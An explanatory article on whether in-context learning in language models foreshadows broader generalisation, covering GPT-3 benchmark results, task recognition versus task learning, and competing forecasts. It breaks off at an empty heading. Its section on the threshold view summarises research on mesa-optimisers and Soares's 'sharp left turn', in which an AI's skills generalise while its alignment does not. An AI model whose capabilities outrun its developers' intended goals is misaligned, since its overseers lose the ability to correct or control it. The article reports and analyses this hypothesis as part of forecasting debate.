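# In-context learning as a possible precursor of broader generalisation in AI models

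## What in-context learning is, and why forecasters care about it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained AI model to get better at a task by using material in its input, without any change to the model itself. It is best known in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which predict how a piece of text continues. A user can often get such a model to do something unusual by putting a few worked examples in the input, with no further training.

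Suppose someone gives a language model this text to continue:

> A warm, funny film with a superb cast → negative
>
> Two hours I will never get back → positive
>
> The best thing I have seen all year → negative
>
> Dull, clumsy and far too long → positive
>
> A joy from start to finish →

The four examples are mislabelled, so praise goes with the label "negative". A model that learns from them answers "negative", while one that relies on what it learned about film reviews in training answers "positive". Both behaviours occur in practice, and *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) links learning from the examples to larger models.

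In-context learning became a research subject in its own right when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 of a word. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which stay fixed while people use the model. From the weights and the incoming text, the model computes activations, temporary numbers that represent the text so far. It stores some of the activations for earlier tokens in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, enough for between 10 and 100 worked examples.

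Whatever a model learns from the mislabelled reviews is therefore stored in its activations. If the model is given the fifth review again in a new input, without the other four, it no longer has what it learned from them.

### Two loops of learning

Brown and colleagues described the process as two nested loops. The outer loop is training. The model predicts each next token in its training text (for GPT-3, 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia), and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The inner loop runs within a single stretch of text, where the weights stay fixed and the model adapts only through its activations.

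Training, the outer loop, can produce in-context learning, the inner loop, without anyone designing it. If a phrasebook page has English on the left and French on the right, a model that has picked up the pattern after three lines will predict the French half of the fourth line better than a model that treats each line as new. Training favours weights that make such predictions well. Other documents, such as lists of spelling corrections or sets of exam answers, repeat different patterns, so weights that exploit repetition in general reduce the error on all of them. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) extend this reasoning in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, counting any use of context that improves later predictions, including the use of instructions, as a kind of in-context learning.

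Researchers call the two loops together meta-learning, or learning to learn. Brown and colleagues reserved the name "in-context learning" for the inner loop, and they said explicitly that the name leaves open whether the inner loop learns anything new or only finds the right skill among those the outer loop has already stored.

### The GPT-3 result

Earlier work had found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. Brown and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning might also improve smoothly with size, since it depends on skills the model has absorbed into its weights. To test this, they trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on the same amount of text and with the same context window. They then gave each model the same tasks with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language, a one-shot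 prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt includes several, usually as many as fit in the context window.

The outcome is clearest on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. The few-shot prompts held 32 examples per task, and the scores are averages on the development set, the part of the data researchers use for their own checks.

| Weights | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot minus zero-shot |
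|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 9.6 |
| 350 million | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 8.8 |
| 760 million | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 10.4 |
| 2.7 billion | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 14.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 | 11.3 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 12.5 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 15.0 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the zero-shot score rose by 17.6 points and the few-shot score by 23. Brown and colleagues saw the same pattern when they pooled 42 benchmarks, although they warned against treating the pooled figure as rigorous. They cautiously suggested that larger models are better meta-learners. This finding set off the forecasting debate. The widening gap suggested that larger models both knew more and made better use of the prompt, since greater knowledge alone could have raised both scores equally.

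The one-shot scores complicate this a little, because the largest model gained more than the smallest only from the examples after the first. A single example raised the smallest model's score by 13.8 points and the largest model's by 10.7. Going from one example to 32 then lowered the smallest model's score by 4.2 points and raised the largest model's by 4.3.

Some of the gap also may not reflect anything learned about the task. One of the eight SuperGLUE tasks asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The models scored 0 zero-shot, and GPT-3 scored 49.4 on the test set with examples, about the 50 expected from random guessing. The examples seem to have conveyed what an answer should look like but nothing about word meanings, yet this task accounts for about six points of the 15-point gap. Something similar happened on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last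 word of a passage. Fill-in-the-blank examples make it clear that exactly one word is wanted, and with them GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, though the smallest model did worse.

To test GPT-3 on more novel tasks, Brown and colleagues invented word puzzles that were unlikely to appear in its training text. In one, the model had to recover a word after random punctuation marks or spaces were inserted between its letters. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning the puzzle at test time, though they could not rule out that the training text contained something similar.

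### Recognising a task and learning one

The doubt about the puzzles applies to in-context learning generally, and Brown and colleagues listed it among the limitations of their work. They suggested a spectrum with translation at one end, because no model could work out French from a few dozen sentence pairs and must have learned it in training. Made-up puzzles are nearer the other end. They added that it is also unclear how much people learn from scratch.

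Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the two ends into definitions. Task recognition is using the examples to identify a task the model already knows. Task learning is using them to work out a mapping from inputs to labels that the model did not already have. What separates the two is whether the pairing matters. Write $x_i$ for the example inputs, $y_i$ for their labels and $x_{\text{test}}$ for the new case. A model that only recognises tasks satisfies

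$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

A pure recogniser's answer depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, not on how they are paired. In the film example, the four reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to identify the task as judging sentiment, whether the labels are right or wrong. A pure recogniser therefore gives the ordinary answer in both cases, and only a model that uses the pairings can give the reversed one.

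The distinction matters for extrapolation because only task learning can, in principle, reach beyond the tasks that training put into the weights. A few-shot score combines recognition and learning, so a forecaster can't tell from a rising score alone which is improving. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two compete during training, so they need not improve together. The boundary between them is also less firm than the equation suggests. Pan and colleagues concede that a model which appears to learn a new mapping may be matching the examples to a more abstract concept from training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition.

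### Two neighbours of in-context learning

People often confuse in-context learning with generalisation from training, which means doing well on cases or tasks that differ from those in the training data. A model that correctly labels a film review that was not in its training data, with no examples in the prompt, is generalising from training, and everything it needs is in its weights. The zero-shot column in the GPT-3 table mostly measures this. In-context learning is the difference that material in the prompt makes. The columns do not separate the two perfectly, because a zero-shot prompt still contains an instruction, which is also context.

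Continual learning means learning from experience after deployment and retaining what was learned, usually by changing the weights, without losing older knowledge. If a film magazine actually used the reversed labels, its staff would have to put the rule or the examples into every input to a model that had only in-context learning. A model capable of continual learning would learn the rule in its first week and still follow it a year later without a reminder, while labelling reviews in the ordinary way for everyone else.

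### Why forecasters care

Much of human work depends on learning on the job, which is why forecasts of AI progress so often depend on this group of abilities. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz says a key question is how heavily further progress will depend on continual learning. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models still lack the general ability, and he cites what AI companies do as evidence. The companies spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, to teach them particular skills such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this effort would be pointless if the companies were close to a system that learns as people do, since the system could learn Excel by itself. When he put the argument to Dario Amodei, the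 head of the AI company Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Amodei granted that there was "a genuine puzzle" and guessed that it probably did not matter.

In-context learning matters to this dispute because it is the one form of learning after training that models clearly have. It is evidence about the forms they lack only if it is a precursor of them. A forecaster who calls it a precursor is claiming both that the early and later forms share a mechanism and that the early form predicts the later one.

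One ability can easily predict another without sharing a mechanism with it. Among schoolchildren, height predicts reading ability because both increase with age, but height is not a precursor of reading. Model size could similarly explain a link between in-context learning and broader generalisation, since larger models do better at few-shot tasks and at nearly everything else. A correlation across model sizes is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Stronger evidence would be that, among models of similar size and training, those that learn better from context go on to generalise more broadly. It is also possible that the two share a mechanism but in-context learning doesn't predict broader generalisation. The circuits that copy a pattern from the prompt might contribute to any broader learner but reach their ceiling early, so that further gains would have to come from elsewhere.

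Forecasters also use in-context learning more loosely, as a historical precedent for how another ability might develop. In a passage of his essay quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel expects that solving continual learning "will feel like solving in context learning", with an impressive first demonstration, as with GPT-3, and then years of improvement with no single moment of arrival. This prediction about pace could be right even if the two abilities have nothing in common inside the model.

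Forecasters who take the precursor claim seriously fall into three camps. Some hold the steady-growth view, that in-context learning is an early form of general learning ability and improves smoothly with training. Others hold the threshold view, that it could quickly become much more powerful once it passes some level. The rest hold the bounded view, that it recombines what training stored in the model's weights and levels off when it reaches the limits of that material.

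GPT-3's results offer some support for each of them. Average SuperGLUE scores rise with model size, with few setbacks. On the puzzle with inserted punctuation, accuracy with a hundred examples rose from 27% for the 13-billion-weight model to 67% for the next model up, but that model was more than thirteen times as large, so the improvement may be less sudden than it looks. Every model scored below 1% on reading words spelled backwards, however many examples it had. This may have more to do with tokens than with learning, since a model that receives text in word-sized pieces does not directly see the letters it has to reverse.

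## The view that it is an early general learning ability that grows steadily

People who hold the steady-growth view think that language models already have a general ability to learn, and that in-context learning is an early, weak form of it. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), made the case soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Dario Amodei made a similar one in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Set out as premises, their reasoning is roughly this:

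1. A model that has to predict varied text makes fewer errors if it learns from the earlier part of each document, so training produces that kind of learning.
2. The broader the training, the more general the learning becomes, because a separate trick for every task stops paying.
3. A longer context window gives the same ability more experience to work with.
4. More training and longer contexts will therefore take models most of the way to human-like learning, with no new method.

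Amodei said he wasn't sure that existing methods would produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he expected them to get a large fraction of the way there. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, which he thought had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

### Why training would produce a learner

The phrasebook example in the previous section illustrates the first premise, and Lampinen and colleagues give it a general form. They compare two ideal predictors. One sees only the current item in a sequence, $o_t$, and its position $t$. The other sees everything up to that point. Context matters in a task if the second predictor does better on average:

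$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\pi^*(o_1,\dots,o_t)\right)\right] < \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\pi^*(o_t,t)\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of error, $\pi^*$ is the best possible rule given what the predictor can see, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sequences. The paper prints the two sides reversed, which contradicts its definition of a lower loss as better. Lampinen and colleagues propose that training on any sequences of this kind will produce some in-context learning.

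Few-shot learning is then one kind of in-context learning among many. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. A model that gets both right has used the context to work out what "it" refers to, which Lampinen and colleagues count as a modest kind of in-context learning. They also count continuing a series of measurements, playing a role described in the prompt, and using explanations attached to worked examples. When the tasks in a prompt are related, some models learn the later ones faster than the earlier ones, so they seem to improve at learning within a single input.

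This wider family fits the steady-growth view because it makes few-shot learning look like a stage in a long development. Very simple networks in the early 1990s could already make a verb agree with a subject several words back. GPT-1 and GPT-2 made progress on sentences like the one about the trophy, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples. These results are not directly comparable, because researchers generally tested the earlier models on the trophy sentences after further training on that task. Lampinen and colleagues warn that useful context in the training data doesn't guarantee learning that generalises. A program that only tracks which words tend to occur together will adapt to the topic of an article but won't generalise beyond that.

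The second premise therefore needs an explanation of why the learning would become general, and Gwern's essay offers one. In the case of addition, a network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure would take up, so it memorises early in training. But GPT-3's training text contains far more sums than the model could store, and after enough of them, the general procedure takes less space than memorising the answers. Gwern applies the same reasoning to learning itself. If documents contain a great many slightly different tasks, storing a solution to each takes more space than storing one procedure that works out the task from the context.

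Some evidence for this came from video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, whereas agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. This shows that training on more varied levels can push a network from memorising to generalising, but not how far the effect reaches, because the new levels came from the same game.

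Gwern expected prediction error to keep falling smoothly, but he allows for a phase transition when a network switches from memorised sums to real arithmetic. He also suspects that GPT-2 was too small, or trained too briefly, to find the general learning procedure that GPT-3 found. Sudden gains in single skills are compatible with the steady-growth view if they come at different times and add up to a gradual rise. A sudden gain in the learning procedure itself would fit the threshold view better.

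Gwern had not always believed the argument. Even if a perfect predictor of human text would have to be intelligent, training might never get close to one. It might need more text than exists, or the models might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3's prediction error was about as low as the trend from smaller models implied. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that the hypothesis was holding up. However, a trend in prediction error is an indirect guide to a trend in learning. In the 2020 essay, Gwern acknowledged that he could estimate how much lower a future model's error would be, but knew of nobody who could say which abilities the lower error would bring.

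### Amodei's spectrum from evolution to reaction

Amodei told Patel that he had seen the second premise hold true while working on the early GPT models at OpenAI. As he remembered it, GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other text. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

His example from that period is house prices. Suppose a prompt lists houses of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 square feet at \$210,000, \$290,000 and \$410,000, followed by one of 2,500 square feet with no price. Linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the first three, gives about \$503,000 for the fourth. Amodei recalled that a model given a list like this would complete the pattern, though not very well, without having seen that exact list before. He gave no measurements. The model may already have learned that price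 rises with size, so the example doesn't settle whether it was learning a task or recognising one.

A sceptic can object that models train on trillions of tokens to get that far, while no person hears or reads trillions of words. Amodei grants the difference but argues that training should not be compared with a person's learning alone. A person is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a model starts from random weights, so training has to provide some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in childhood.

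He orders the human processes from slowest to fastest: evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction. He places training, including reinforcement learning, between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. On this account, it is fair to judge a model's efficiency as a learner by how it uses the material in its context window after training. The spectrum is an analogy, so it can't show that in-context learning will move towards the long-term end. But it does explain how someone could consider the models inefficient to train and still think they are good learners.

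Patel pressed the previous section's point about reinforcement learning, that a model that could learn on the fly wouldn't need practice environments for Excel or web browsers. Amodei replied that Anthropic wants a variety of environments, for the same reason that GPT-2 needed text from all over the web, and expects the model to generalise from them to other tasks. He said Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill, but he would not speak for other companies. If he is right, each new batch of environments should also improve performance on tasks that no environment covers.

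### On-the-job learning, "but a little weaker"

Amodei told Patel that in-context learning resembles the learning people do on the job, "but a little weaker" and shorter-lived. He said a person would need days or weeks to read a million words, while a model can take in a million tokens at once.

Amodei's main evidence is coding. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the code was not one of the main complaints he saw about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Patel answered that programming is a special case, because code is a written record of what earlier workers learned, and few other jobs leave one. Amodei took this as support for his view, because if a model gets everything it needs by reading that record into its context, it does not need to learn on the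 job.

Both points can be true, and together they limit the claim that context can replace months of experience to cases where someone has written the experience down. Patel's example was a video editor who spends six months learning Patel's tastes and those of his audience. Much of that knowledge is never written down. Amodei expected a future model to recover it by studying past edits, reading reactions online and asking the staff questions, so collecting the record would be part of the model's job.

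The third premise depends on how long the context window can become. Patel observed that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range for about two years, and that users report worse results with very long inputs. Amodei called this an engineering problem. A company has to train the model on long inputs and find enough memory on its chips for the key-value cache, and quality may suffer if it trains on short inputs and serves long ones. He added that he no longer follows the details as closely as he did in the days of GPT-3.

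*The huge potential implications of long context inference*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, offers some evidence in his favour. It reports that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 10 million tokens and held it back because of the cost. But it also notes that models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes go badly wrong long before their windows are full, so cost can't be the only obstacle. A later section covers the measured limits.

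### How much experience fits in a context window

A simple calculation shows why longer windows attract people who hold this view. Suppose a worker takes in 30,000 tokens of text a day, about the length of three research papers. A window of 15 million tokens would then hold

$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}}{30{,}000 \text{ tokens a day}} = 500 \text{ days}$$

That is two years of work at 250 working days a year, long enough for most new employees to become experienced. The window is only fifteen times as long as the million tokens Amodei mentioned.

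The result depends heavily on what counts as experience. Epoch AI uses the same 30,000 tokens for reading and adds a worker's thoughts. Six hours of thinking at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, comes to 45,000 words or about 60,000 tokens, which brings the day's total to roughly 100,000. Including what is on the worker's screen takes far more tokens, since Epoch AI assumes two images a second at 250 tokens each. The table applies these rates to both window sizes.

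| What the record contains | Rate | 1 million tokens hold | 15 million tokens hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the worker reads | 30,000 tokens a day | 33 days | 500 days |
| Reading and thinking | 100,000 tokens a day | 10 days | 150 days |
| Images of the screen | 500 tokens a second | 33 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

The same window holds two working years or one working day, depending on what is recorded. The 500-day figure assumes that the job consists mostly of text and that someone records the corrections and conversations a person would learn from. Better image compression would help with the last row, as would recording selectively instead of storing two images a second of an unchanged screen.

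The calculation also assumes that a model can use the whole window about as well as a short prompt, and that having a record is as good as having learned from it. An editor with two years' experience has forgotten most individual edits but kept the judgement they produced, whereas a model given the full record has to form that judgement again each time it works. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* makes the stronger claim that if the right idea lies outside the hypotheses a model can consider, it will stay outside "regardless of context size".

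Amodei gave a larger figure in July 2025, when he told the podcast host Kantrowitz (2025), in *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, that nothing in principle prevented a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. That looks low for a lifetime, since over 70 years it comes to about 3,900 words a day, or half an hour of speech at 125 words a minute. He said that such a window would fill many, but not all, of the gaps left by the lack of continual learning.

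### What a smooth trend is made of

Amodei's confidence comes largely from years of regular progress, but two different processes could produce the same smooth curve. One company might teach its model twenty new skills every quarter, each with its own training data. The model's average score on a broad set of tests would rise steadily, even if it never got better at learning anything it wasn't taught. Another company's model might improve at the same rate because its general learning ability was growing. The two models' scores could match for years, but only the second would be able to handle a task it hadn't been prepared for.

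Patel's point about environments built for particular skills is a reason to suspect that the first process is at work. If building these environments accounts for the trend, progress will continue only in the skills for which someone keeps paying to build them.

A defender of the steady-growth view can reply that the scores are too closely related for the skills to have been taught separately. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks (standard tests) rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Separately taught skills ought to produce a larger drop between categories. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also looked for the underlying dimensions along which models differ,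 and found one large dimension, a second of borderline significance, and nothing else distinguishable from noise. Companies that taught unrelated skills according to their own priorities would probably produce more dimensions.

Epoch AI itself points out a weakness in this reply in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so scores from models spanning a long period will correlate partly because newer models are better at everything. The same caution applies to Krakauer (2026), who found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025. A company that trains on more skills every year, with more computing power, would also raise all its scores together.

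The correlations are evidence against the idea that models progress by acquiring unrelated skills. They can't show that the shared factor is an ability to learn, because growing knowledge would produce similar correlations, and none of them measures how much a model gains from its context. The smooth trend is stronger evidence that scores will keep rising than that models are getting better at learning.

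### What the view predicts

Steady growth can be fast. Amodei expects fairly steep "smooth exponentials", and he estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. If in-context learning behaves the same way, the benefit of examples should keep increasing as models grow and train on more data, without a long plateau or a sudden leap.

The view also makes predictions that a rising average score can't test. A model with a month of records from a job should do the job better than the same model with a week of them, even in cases unlike any in the records. Broader training should increase the advantage of having more records, even for jobs left out of the training. Over time, companies should need less special preparation for each new skill. If context windows and training budgets grow many times over in the next several years and companies still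 need a new environment for every piece of office software, the second premise will look wrong.

Amodei estimated when one version of the claim might come true. Patel asked when he would have no preference between a human editor who had worked with him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei guessed one to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2029, but called this more like 50/50.

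## The view that it could grow sharply past a threshold

Amodei's estimate assumes that models will keep getting better at learning at roughly their present rate. People who hold the threshold view expect that rate to rise sharply. Like those who expect steady growth, they think training on varied material produces a learner inside the model. In their view, this learner is weak at first, and nearly everything the model does well comes straight from training. Eventually the learner becomes good enough to improve its own methods during a task, and the better methods help it find others. Its skill then rises in many fields at once, faster than further training alone would raise it.

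The sharpness comes from that feedback. Suppose that each lesson a model learns during a task lets it learn $r$ further lessons on average. If it starts with one lesson and $r$ is below 1, it ends with

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

That comes to 2 lessons when $r$ is 0.5, 10 when $r$ is 0.9 and 100 when $r$ is 0.99. Once $r$ reaches 1, the total keeps growing until the task ends or the context window fills up. A slow, steady rise in $r$ could therefore look like very little progress for years and then a great deal. But the sum includes only correct lessons. A model that builds on its own mistakes gets worse, so $r$ depends on both how fast the model learns and how well it checks its work.

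The writers who developed this argument each supplied a part of it, and several of them never mention in-context learning.

### How training could build a learner late

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain how a learner can arise inside a model in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on a goal represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good weights, and it may produce a model that is also an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. "Mesa-optimiser" is a narrower term than "learner", because a model can pick up a pattern from its context without searching for anything.

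The paper appeared a year before GPT-3, and its argument does not refer to in-context learning. It does discuss two reinforcement-learning projects that produced something close to it. In one, a network handled very different environments without retraining for each, and its developers concluded that it must be running its own learning procedure.

Hubinger and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show when training would favour an internal optimiser. They measure the work of finding a good policy, or way of acting, in bits. Each bit halves the number of options, so ten bits narrow 1,024 options down to one. Suppose the environment contains $N$ situations that each need a different policy, and training supplies $P$ bits of work in total. Training can spend $f(x)$ of them on building an internal optimiser, which then supplies $x$ bits in whatever situation it meets. It divides the rest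 among the $N$ situations. The work that goes into each situation is

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this largest. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second doesn't, so a more varied environment favours the internal optimiser. Gwern's argument about breadth reaches much the same conclusion.

Whether the change is smooth or sharp depends on $f(x)$, the number of bits an optimiser needs. Hubinger and colleagues leave this function open, but they suggest that much of an optimisation algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. One example is $N = 40$ and $f(x) = 100 + x^2$, where even the weakest optimiser needs 100 bits.

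| Total training, in bits | Bits per situation, ready-made policies only | Bits per situation, best internal optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | not affordable |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 5 | 10 |
| 500 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 32.5 |

Up to about 107 bits, ready-made policies are the better choice. Just beyond that point, each extra bit of training improves performance about seven times as much as before. Performance doesn't jump at the crossover, because the two options are equally good there. In this example, the faster improvement ends at 500 bits, and the earlier rate returns.

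A true jump in performance would require training to find the optimiser late. Training changes the weights in small steps, most of which must improve performance, so it can miss an algorithm whose partial versions perform badly. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. If training first reached the optimiser at 500 bits, performance could jump from 12.5 towards 20.

They describe their model as a toy, and its assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy favours their conclusion. Real tasks overlap, so a skill learned for one often works for others. They also note that developers of many models use far more computing power to train them than to run them, which favours doing most of the work in training.

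### When a complicated method overtakes a simple one

In *Emergent deception and emergent optimization* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt connects this kind of reasoning to language models and treats in-context learning as a past case of emergence, a change in kind that comes from an increase in scale. His rule for finding future cases is to look for abilities that current models lack and that would reduce their prediction error. In-context learning fits this rule in hindsight because it helps a model predict text. He also cites evidence, examined in a later section, that one form of it appears at a bend in the training curve.

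Steinhardt adds that an ability can emerge when a complicated method starts to beat a simple one. Asking a small model to write out its reasoning before answering makes its answers worse, because it gets too many of the steps wrong. A large model gets enough of them right for the same request to help. In that case people switched methods by changing their prompts, but he argues that a model can also switch internally.

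Steinhardt suggests that planning could be the next such change. People write with plans in mind and write about other people's plans, so a model that represents plans well should predict text better. Planning also works only if several steps all go right, so it may be useless for a long time before it starts to help. The same could be true of a stronger kind of in-context learning, though Steinhardt doesn't claim this. He cautions that an ability predicted this way may never appear, because prediction error might stop falling or other abilities might reduce the error instead.

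### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute forecasts a sudden rise in generalisation. He expects some AI system to begin generalising so far beyond its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without being trained for its most impressive feats. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Humans were never selected for rocket engineering, yet they reached the Moon, and records for speed, altitude and cargo rose abruptly once they built machines.

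Soares calls this change a "sharp left turn". He worries mainly that the system's skill would carry over to the new fields but its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intended, would not. The forecast about skill can be judged separately from this worry.

He expects skills to rise together because a system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately from different training tasks. Those lessons share a logical structure, just as the many facts about counting apples all follow from a few laws of arithmetic. He thinks a system that gets close enough to general methods of thinking would tend to acquire them fully. The AI he describes doesn't redesign itself, and he points out that humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

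Soares doesn't mention in-context learning in the post, and a left turn could happen during training and end up entirely in the weights. But when a model with fixed weights faces a problem its training didn't cover, it has to work out anything new from its context. If Soares is right about general methods, in-context learning is one place where they would show.

His forecast is hard to test in advance. He says he is summarising his position more than arguing for it, and that most of the early evidence he expected has already appeared. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a left turn, but he can't yet specify those levels.

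### Was human evolution a special case?

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, accepts that human abilities rose abruptly but attributes this to a cause that he thinks AI training lacks. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only genes reach the next generation, and they change slowly. Culture let people also pass on some of what they had learned.

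Pope estimates how much learning this made available. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. On his account, individual brains had been improving smoothly, but this mattered little until what they learned could accumulate.

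He argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to recover, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. He also cites a meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop, and a later study that removed almost all of the inner-loop computation with little loss of performance. However, researchers designed that inner loop, so the result is weak evidence about a learner that arises during training without being designed.

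Pope doesn't discuss in-context learning either. He doesn't rule out fast progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather new data that makes them more capable. But he expects both processes to be less abrupt than the human case, and to broaden a system's abilities only as its training data broadens.

A commenter replied that humans seem to have had at least two such turns. Culture may explain the first, but progress jumped again after enough modern humans were living together, which suggests a cause in human intelligence itself. Another possible reply is that people have to judge which ideas are sound and build on those, as well as pass on knowledge. If current models are weak at that judgement, improving it could set off rapid progress even though they can already share information easily.

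Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has questioned the idea of a threshold more directly. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he rejects Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo sees a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, because he thinks a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them abstractly. In a comment on Soares's post, he also asked whether raising a child counts as a real example of developing intelligence. Children mostly improve gradually, so the choice of example affects the forecast. A sharp rise is still possible on a continuous spectrum, since a system could cross part of it quickly, as in the table above.

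### Two memories with nothing between them

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) describes how a sharp rise could happen without in-context learning itself improving. An overhang is unused ability that adding one missing part would release. Language models have two very large memories. Their weights hold more facts than a person could learn in several lifetimes, and their context windows can hold a book's worth of material to learn from.

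Because nothing passes from the context to the weights, the essay compares the models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. If developers could connect the context to the weights, a model could keep what it learned while working and build on it. The essay concludes that this could produce "a step change in general capability" if continual learning is the main bottleneck.

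This argument is compatible with much of the bounded view, because it looks to changes in the weights for anything fundamentally new.

The evidence that the two memories can be joined comes mainly from Google Research. Its Titans design includes a memory module that changes its own weights during use when the input is surprising. A later design, Hope, has parts that change at different speeds. In one experiment, models had to learn in turn two languages with little written material, Manchu and Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the second language largely displaced the first. A version with three levels of memory did nearly as well as a model that had learned only one language. These experiments used models of up to about 8 billion weights, and it is unclear whether the methods work at the size of leading models.

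Pope's explanation of the human case gives this argument some support. Before culture, each generation's learning was lost when it died, much as a model's learning is lost when the conversation ends. But the comparison doesn't establish how much learning there is to save. If one token counts as one brain update, which is a very rough equivalence, a million-token window holds less than a thousandth of the 1.2 billion updates in Pope's human generation. However, a company can run many copies of a model at once and might be able to combine what they learn.

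One commenter on the overhang essay thinks a lack of suitable data is the larger obstacle. Books and documents contain few records of someone failing, receiving feedback and gradually improving, so training gives models little practice at learning from long experience. If so, joining the two memories would add little capability until developers collected such records. Another commenter answered that deployed models would supply these records, but the first replied that models need them earlier, during training, to learn how to learn.

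Developers may also use up the overhang gradually. They already give models written notes, summaries of past conversations and tools for searching stored documents. The essay acknowledges that such aids might be enough, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Lasting changes to the weights would also be expensive, because companies save money by serving many users from one set. The first customers would probably be firms that could justify paying for their own model.

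Even the essay's comparison with recent progress suggests a steeper trend more than a single leap. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of tasks they can complete doubled about every seven months over six years, and every four to five months from 2024. Task length grows about 3.3 times in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about 6.3 times if it doubles every four and a half. Many people credit reinforcement learning for the faster growth, and the essay suggests that continual learning could have a similar effect.

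### A jump in ability and a jump in its effects

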